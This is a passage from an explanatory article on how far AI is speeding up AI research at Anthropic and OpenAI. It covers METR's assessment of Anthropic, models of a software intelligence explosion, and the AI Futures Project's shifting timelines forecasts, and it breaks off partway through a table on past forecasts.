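Anthropic's public estimates rose quickly in the months before METR's assessment. In its August risk report, the company said AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, as Benzinga (2026) reported.

The private version's central estimate was closer to the threshold, at just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had sped up 1.97-fold. It concluded that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,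 research group says*.

In September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The index measures who does the research rather than how fast it goes, so leading a quarter of the work could have little effect on speed if it was the easiest quarter or if people would have done it nearly as quickly. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also published in September, estimated an acceleration of 1.5-fold or more, according to Mowshowitz. The estimate of 1.7 in the later Haiku 5.5 card happens to match the AI Futures Project's figure, but it measures overall acceleration, not AI's contribution.

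These numbers have formal consequences because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, two conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of that research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

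In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company already has. Whether it meets the first condition is debatable because the comparison is with the *fastest* earlier rate. If 2024 and most of 2025 were unusually slow for Anthropic, doubling the pace of those years might not be enough. The second condition is easier to meet because it requires only a plausible cause.

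METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace and say where it stands under the policy.

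### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene.

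dprkay estimates from one of OpenAI's charts that spending on these agents doubled between 10 July and 15 August, reaching $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. The cost to OpenAI may be far lower if the chart uses the prices that customers pay. High spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much they speed up the research.

Naam finds frequent failures in OpenAI's data on real research tasks. These failures are a serious obstacle to replacing researchers but a smaller one to assisting them, since a researcher can run several agents at once and keep only the useful results. Anthropic's staff say their own speed-up comes mainly from this kind of assistance, so OpenAI's agents could make its research considerably faster even if they are too unreliable to work alone.

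## Could the speed-up sustain itself?

AI could double the pace of research without the pace rising any further. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI sped up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could in turn build a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

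Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the speed-up might not sustain itself, because each machine may be harder to improve than the last. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), some people use it for any feedback from AI into its own development, while others require growth faster than exponential or the absence of human researchers. They ask instead whether the acceleration could be self-sustaining, with AI progress continuing to speed up even if the human workforce and the supply of hardware stopped growing.

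### How each doubling affects the next

Sceptics often object that AI could not design and manufacture better chips quickly enough for an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether better software alone could cause one. A simple model has one main parameter, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI can do with a given amount of hardware.

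Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Because ideas get harder to find, each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI now works at twice the rate, so:

**Time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

If *r* is 1.5, the next doubling needs 1.59 times as much research and takes about 21% less time. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about 35% longer. If *r* is 1, the research needed and the speed both double, so the time stays the same. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

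| r | Change in time per doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | None | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years 2 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 3 weeks | 2 years 2 months |

With *r* at 1.5, the time each doubling takes shrinks so fast that an infinite number would fit into about 29 months. Real algorithms have limits, so *r* would have to fall before then. The model can show whether progress would speed up for a while, but not how far AI would get before the acceleration ended.

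Ideas get harder to find in every row, including those where progress accelerates. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose economic model is described in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But to rule one out, they would have to show that the difficulty is rising fast enough to keep *r* below 1.

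### What is the value of r?

If the pace of progress has been fairly steady, an analyst can estimate *r* from two growth rates:

**r = log(yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency) ÷ log(yearly growth in research effort)**

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort has also tripled each year, because staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. This puts *r* at 1, the dividing line.

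Cunningham and colleagues also collect other estimates of algorithmic progress, which would put *r* on either side of it. The values of *r* below use their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training on text, for the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training on text | 1.0 |
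| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, a later estimate | 2.1 |

Research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies do not publish how much of their research budgets goes to running these agents. If it is now a large part, research effort is growing much faster than threefold, and *r* is lower than these figures imply unless algorithms are also improving faster.

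Estimates for other kinds of software also vary. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, puts *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Data on image recognition, which is closer to AI research, suggest about 1.4. In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from such evidence that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

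Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated the result in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They let *r* start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall as software approached its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, more than three years of progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They chose the range for *r* largely by judgement, so these probabilities are best taken as a summary of their views.

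### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea for a better algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs for its products. A million AI researchers with the same chips could propose far more experiments than they could run.

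How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Drivers and taxis have an elasticity near zero, because a second driver can't do much without a second taxi. AI labour might replace experiments more easily, by choosing better ones, learning more from each result or running smaller tests. The table shows how total research changes if AI labour grows but computing power for experiments does not, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

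| Elasticity of substitution | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.6 | 4.6× | 36× |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding AI labour can increase research only up to a limit. At 0.5, research can at most double, so the feedback loop would soon fade. At 1, there is no limit, but research grows only with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation of the labour uplift at Anthropic. At an elasticity of 1, if doubling software efficiency only doubles AI labour, *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

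Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated it in two ways:

- **Total computing power:** They counted all the computation available for research. The elasticity came out at about 2.6, which means AI labour could replace much of the computing power.
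- **Frontier experiments:** They divided that computation by the size of the largest models, to estimate how many experiments near the frontier a company could run. The elasticity came out at about zero, which means more labour would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

The estimates diverge because the largest models have grown along with the companies' computing power. A company with a hundred times as many chips could run many more small experiments but perhaps no more full-sized ones. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in a large model, the higher elasticity is more plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and both are among the economists who wrote it.

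AI companies could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

Better algorithms could ease the shortage of hardware by reducing the computation each experiment needs, but some of them help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithmic improvements are useful only up to a level set by the computation available for training. In that case, if the amount of hardware stops growing, AI's ability stops improving, no matter how many improvements AI researchers find. Past algorithms may have helped mainly large models only because companies expected to train such models, so researchers who knew that hardware would stay fixed might look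 for a different kind of improvement.

### Other brakes on the loop

Training a new model takes time as well as chips. If each generation needs three months of training, a company can't produce more than four generations a year, however quickly its AI designs them. The company could use some efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the model more capable, and it could improve an existing model with better tools or further training. The need to retrain would therefore slow an acceleration but probably not prevent it. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* considers retraining, costly experiments and diminishing returns, and similarly finds that none of them is decisive.

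Diminishing returns could affect AI agents more than human researchers. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks all the fruit it can reach, and running it for longer adds little. A better model might find improvements that the previous one couldn't, so whether the speed-up sustains itself depends on how much further improvement each generation can find.

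The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about the supply of easy improvements. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI suddenly became very good at, where persistence can uncover many results that people have missed. If he is right, AI would have plenty of improvements to find at first, but we still wouldn't know how long the supply would last.

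AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation needed to train a model, and AI reduces one of them to almost zero. Training then needs about half as much computation, and further progress on that process saves very little. Similarly, if the code that runs calculations on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary "growth spurts", which could look like the start of an explosion.

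A shortage of data could also limit the speed-up. AI can produce its own training data for mathematics, but much less easily for work that is hard to check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need a new approach before it can learn from as few examples as people do. If automated researchers found such an approach quickly, the shortage would matter much less.

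### How strong is the loop now?

The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the research AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with two quantities, so the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

**Loop strength = r × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency**

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. The estimate uses the ECI to measure capability, which rises by about 4.5 points when algorithmic efficiency doubles. If *r* is 1, a 4.5-point rise must double research effort to meet this condition, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this estimate Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

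The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which makes the loop strength a little under 0.6. With staff and hardware fixed, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then take about 35% longer than the last.

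The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If the true gain was 1.4- to twofold, the range METR found in its wider survey of technical workers, each point added only 2–4%. The loop would then need to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself. That overlaps with the estimate of five to ten times by Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

Both estimates are based on past data, and the gain in research productivity per ECI point is probably rising. In a test of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's November assessment that recent ECI points have each added more to research productivity than earlier ones did.

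Anthropic's staff polls, if accurate, also suggest a much stronger loop, because reported uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and a newer internal model. That doubling meets the 15% threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher. But if experiments matter as much as labour and the computing power for them stays fixed, doubling labour raises research effort by only 41%, and the gap would have to be less than about 2.3 points.

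METR's note calls the whole calibration very loose and a first draft. It does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because it found no overwhelming evidence for any of the brakes.

A loop can also speed up research a great deal without sustaining itself. If human staff and hardware keep growing at their old rates, the model gives:

**Long-run pace of algorithmic progress = pace without the loop ÷ (1 − loop strength)**

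At a strength of 0.5, the pace doubles and then levels off. At 0.6, it levels off at 2.5 times the original pace. METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast is therefore compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself. A pace that kept rising through 2027 without faster growth in staff or hardware would be much better evidence that the strength had passed 1.

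Hardware can grow too, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total over the threshold even if software alone would not. It would be slower, because companies have to build datacenters and find power for them. Local opposition has already stopped some of that construction, with at least 20 American datacenter projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

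### Superintelligence within a year?

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. She reasoned that better models would speed up Anthropic's researchers further, and that faster research would produce better models sooner. But as easy ideas run out, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the current pace.

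An invented example shows how compounding could produce such a short timescale. Suppose AI is progressing at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after every advance that would once have taken a year. The next such advance takes six months, the one after it takes three, and the infinite series takes 12 months in total. If the pace doubles only after advances that would once have taken three years, the series takes three years. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, a year of work produces what would once have been two years of progress.

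Even if today's pace is measured accurately, Cotra's extrapolation holds only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the difficulty of the remaining ideas slows it down. This must continue until AI is superintelligent. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its understanding had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra herself has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

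Davidson has also built a toy model that predicts superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and colleagues note that this result assumes a "software-only singularity", meaning that software improvements can sustain the acceleration without more hardware. Because the model only estimates how quickly an explosion would unfold under that assumption, it isn't evidence for the assumption itself, and Davidson's result does not independently confirm Cotra's.

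Before the latest evidence, forecasters doubted that even a moderate acceleration would happen. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of progress would more than triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. At that pace, each year would bring gains as large as those from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could do all the research and each successor could still be harder to build than the last.

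An acceleration could also remain confined to work that is easy to check. AI needs to be good at improving algorithms to keep the loop going, but not at running a hospital or judging a legal argument. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could produce an AI that was far better at programming or mathematics than any human but still failed the test for TED-AI, unless its discoveries included better ways to learn everything else.

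## How does a complete timelines model reach its dates?

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, combines much of the evidence discussed so far. It starts from trends in computing power and coding ability, accounts for AI speeding up research as it improves, and projects progress to superintelligence. The group gave much earlier dates in its scenario *AI 2027*, and it has revised its forecasts four times since.

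### From coding to superintelligence

The model treats AI research as having three main inputs: coding labour, computing power for experiments, and research taste. These produce better algorithms, which combine with training computation to give effective compute. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and at choosing experiments, so the next round of research goes faster. The model repeats this calculation in small time steps.

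*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder (AC). During this stage, AI does a growing share of the coding, so researchers can test ideas sooner, but people still choose most of the experiments. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

The next stage is the automation of research taste, which ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Once code is easy to produce, progress depends mainly on computing power for experiments and on choosing those experiments well. The model therefore includes an estimate of how much more the best researcher learns from a given set of experiments than the median researcher does. In August 2026 the group's central estimates were between 4 and 4.35 times as much. The model also includes an estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.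 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, chose a rate about 30% higher than Eli Lifland's.

In the last stage, the intelligence explosion, AI does the research and may reach TED-AI and then superintelligence, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Computing power and research staff | Past data, plus a forecast of future growth |
| Current coding ability | METR's time horizons, staff surveys and experiments |
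| Coding ability needed for an AC | Judgement |
| Gap in taste between the median and best researchers | Judgement |
| Speed at which AI's taste improves | Judgement, informed by a few tests |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Estimates from past progress, which vary widely |

Each author gives a range of plausible values for each uncertain input. A computer picks one value from each range, simulates the future and records when each milestone arrives, then repeats this many times with new values. If half the simulations reach an AC by mid-2028, the model's median date for an AC is mid-2028.

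The spread of dates shows how uncertain the authors are about the inputs, but not whether the equations are right. They therefore adjust the model's output to produce "all-things-considered" forecasts, which are the ones they ask people to use.

### *AI 2027* and its critics

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story with numerical forecasts in its appendices (AXRP, *50*, a 2026 interview with Lifland). In the story, coding agents would greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI would pass the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence would arrive by early 2028 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*).

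These dates were earlier than the authors' medians, though close to the years most of them considered most likely. The model behind the scenario gave a median of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than an AC. Lifland distrusted the model, so he put his own median in 2030.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of this model in 2025. One objection was that under the model's faster version of the time-horizon trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the forecast date hardly depends on how capable AI is today.

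Suppose the next doubling takes four months and an AC is ten doublings away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the AC arrives in 26 months. If today's AI were a thousand times weaker, the AC would be 20 doublings away but would still arrive in 35 months. On an ordinary exponential, where every doubling takes four months, the same change would delay the AC from 40 months to 80. A model with the faster curve therefore gives an early date mostly because of the curve's shape, which the measurements available in 2025 could not establish.

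Lifland agreed with some of titotal's criticisms and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed about the method. Even if later doublings come faster, nothing shows that each should take 10% less time than the one before.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* questioned the forecast of progress after the superhuman coder. The forecasters had estimated how long human researchers would take to reach each later milestone without extra computing power, then divided that time by the speed-up they expected from AI. If people would need ten years for a step and AI made research 20 times as fast, the step would take six months.

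Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that cannot go faster limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and the other 5% takes as long as before, the job goes only 20 times as fast. AI would have to accelerate almost every part of AI research to make it hundreds of times faster.

A commenter replied that the critique had underestimated how much better experiments could become. The commenter guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power ten times as well as the median one. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap (10 × 10) would use it 100 times as well as the best employee. This result depends heavily on the first guess. With the newer estimate of about four, it falls to 16 times.

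The critique also argued that large projects usually take longer than people expect. The reply was that human researchers would face the same delays, so the delays would not change how much faster AI was. That is true only if the delays shrink in proportion when AI takes over, and the wait for a training run to finish does not get shorter because the researcher thinks faster.

The forecast had assumed that developers could use better algorithms almost immediately to train better AI. In August 2026 the group changed the AI Futures Model to include the time needed to train a new AI system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

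### Why the dates moved

The table lists the group's main forecasts, which concern several different milestones.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | Human-level AI | Mid-2027 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* timelines model | Superhuman coder | Median December 2028 |
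| 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | AC | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
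| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | AC | 60% by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

In December 2025 the new model moved the dates for coding automation three to five years later, mainly because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. The two dates for the model itself are the representative ones reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article in the Japanese technology press, which instead attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, datacenters and chips.

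In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than expected. METR had released new time-horizon measurements, and recent models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons grew along an ordinary exponential from that model's 70 minutes, the faster doubling would move his date about 18 months earlier, and the lower requirement would move it another six. His actual median moved about 1.5 years earlier, as did the medians for TED-AI.

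Data supported the change in doubling time, but the change in the requirement was based mostly on a personal impression. Someone who accepted METR's measurements but kept the three-year requirement would have gotten a later date from the same model.

### The August anchors

By August 2026 the model also used coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers, and the leading AI company's revenue to estimate how far away an AC was. These additions were meant to reduce its reliance on time horizons.

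The simple version of the uplift method tracks uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. If this quantity grows exponentially, then:

**Time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))**

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a twofold uplift in August, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold uplift at AC. These estimates put AC about 21 months after August, in May 2028. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

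| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 months | 20-fold | May 2028 |
| 2-fold | 3.5 months | 20-fold | November 2027 |
| 2-fold | 5 months | 32-fold | September 2028 |
| 4-fold | 5 months | 20-fold | September 2027 |
| 1.04-fold | 5 months | 20-fold | April 2030 |

The alternative values all come from the update. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April. The 1.04-fold figure is the low end of a METR study and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend. The full AI Futures Model gives a 32-fold uplift at AC, but the authors thought the true figure was probably lower.

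The date depends much less on the uplift at AC than on today's uplift. This is an advantage over using time horizons, for which estimates of the AC requirement can differ without limit. But today's uplift is also hard to measure. A forecaster who trusts Anthropic's staff gets a date two and a half years earlier than one who trusts the low end of METR's study.

The revenue method assumes that revenue rises exponentially with the ECI. So far revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is roughly a year's progress. The authors expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as their current rate. At that rate, if two people disagree tenfold about how much revenue an AC would bring in, their dates differ by 14 to 17 months. In December the authors had rejected revenue as a way to forecast AGI, partly because nobody knew what threshold to use. In August they still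 gave it less weight than uplift.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing values, although Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

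The authors then adjusted the model's forecasts in different ways:

- Kokotajlo moved the AC one month earlier because events seemed to be following *AI 2027* at about 75% of its pace, and was slightly more confident than the model.
- Lifland moved the AC later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He made the later stages faster because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.
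- Halstead cut the model's probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. For the period from AC to TED-AI, he capped the length of many of the slow simulations and gave a quarter of all simulations a minimum of six months.

Kokotajlo's use of *AI 2027* as a yardstick is open to question. An earlier comparison had found that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from benchmark scores and datacenter construction, while the gain in research productivity was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken its prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the model's later stages depend on how much AI helps researchers.

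The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Only some of the authors had assumed this before, so their earlier dates may have differed partly because they were answering different questions.

### The November update

METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the fastest in the group.

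The simple uplift model helps explain the surprise. If coding uplift was twofold in August and doubled every five months, it would have reached about 2.5-fold in November. Even if AI had sped up all research work that much, Cotra's calculation would put the overall acceleration at only about 1.3- to 1.4-fold. A 1.7-fold acceleration would need a labour uplift of four- to sixfold, which the August trend would not have reached until between April and August 2027.

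An observation this unlikely is a reason to doubt the model. Suppose someone was 80% confident in it and gave the other 20% to a faster model in which the same acceleration had a 40% chance. After seeing the acceleration, they should be about 71% confident in the faster model. METR's estimate could also be too high.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

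| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much research uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
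| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the August simulations had reached a 1.7-fold acceleration by November, so the method discards nearly all of them and relies on the extreme cases that remain. If the model's structure is wrong, discarding simulations doesn't correct it, because the remaining ones share the same structure.

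They also make a strong assumption about research taste. In the median case, AI already matched a median researcher in September 2026 and would have to match the best researchers only five months later. The evidence for the starting point is mixed. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research decisions that are easy to check, but METR's November tests found weak judgement in more open-ended work.

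The simulations that also had a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 gave later dates. Most of those that reached 1.7-fold in November had been below 1.2-fold in May, so their acceleration was increasing faster than the authors' estimates for the two months suggest.

The simpler taste method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Its July date uses single values for the inputs, while its September date allows for uncertainty about them. Both dates would be too late if automation keeps speeding up research, and too early if the recent pace was partly a one-off or AI's taste is worse than assumed.

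Most of the other methods also leave out further acceleration, so their agreement on roughly late 2027 is some evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion having already begun. But several of them use data from Anthropic or METR's assessment of it, so an error in that data or assessment would affect all of those methods. The mid-2028 date relies on staff polls that METR considers very weak evidence. One version of the ECI method uses the same polls, while the other assumes that AI had not meaningfully automated research a year earlier.

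The authors considered whether different inputs or changes to the model's structure could explain why it had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations is that AI's help with coding may rise steeply just before full automation, when systems are close to an AC. A curve based on weaker systems would miss that rise.

Their December revision moved the dates later mainly because they expected less help from AI before full automation. If METR is right, that correction was too large.

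Outside the group, Mowshowitz thought it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He warned that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thought METR's redacted report was "missing too much". Naam's evidence that AI does much worse on real research than on tests counts strongly against dates derived from time horizons. It counts less against the November update, which relies mainly on how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

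### What does the model add?

The model makes disagreements easier to locate. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an AC were about two years apart in April, and anyone can enter both sets of values on the project's website to see which ones cause the difference. The model also makes specific predictions that can turn out to be wrong. It had given METR's finding a probability of less than 4%, whereas someone who had only said in August that AI would speed up research "soon" could have claimed that the finding confirmed their forecast.

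But the model is a poor check on its authors' judgement, because they choose its most important inputs and then adjust its output. It is also unclear whether their adjustments make its dates more accurate. In August Lifland thought his 2030 median for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028. Three months later he expected a SAR, which is harder to build, in 2027. If that happens, the old model's date will have been too late, and his adjustment will have moved it even later.

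The code can also contain mistakes that changing the inputs would not reveal. Until August, the model was fitted to current trends as if AI were not yet speeding up research. This made its dates too early, because the fit attributed the existing trend to slower growth in effective compute, and the model then added AI's contribution on top.

The group's central dates for coding automation have moved by a year or more in both directions since April 2025, and they could move that much again. Spring 2027 will provide an early test of the November forecast. If AI is still speeding up Anthropic's progress by only about 1.7-fold then, the simulations that gave a February date will have been wrong, and a SAR in 2027 will depend on the slower methods.

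## How accurate have past forecasts been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* recounts that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, told their funder to expect "a significant advance" from ten men working for two months.

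Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy after encountering the argument that AI's history of hype is a reason to distrust new predictions. Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts show that leading experts can badly misjudge how hard a problem is. But these failures are weak evidence about whether deep learning will stall, because Simon and Minsky had no measured trend to extrapolate and were judging methods that researchers have largely abandoned.

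Later forecasters were less optimistic. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers about 32 specific milestones. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". Since then, forecasters have more often underestimated progress.

### Forecasts that have resolved

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

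| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
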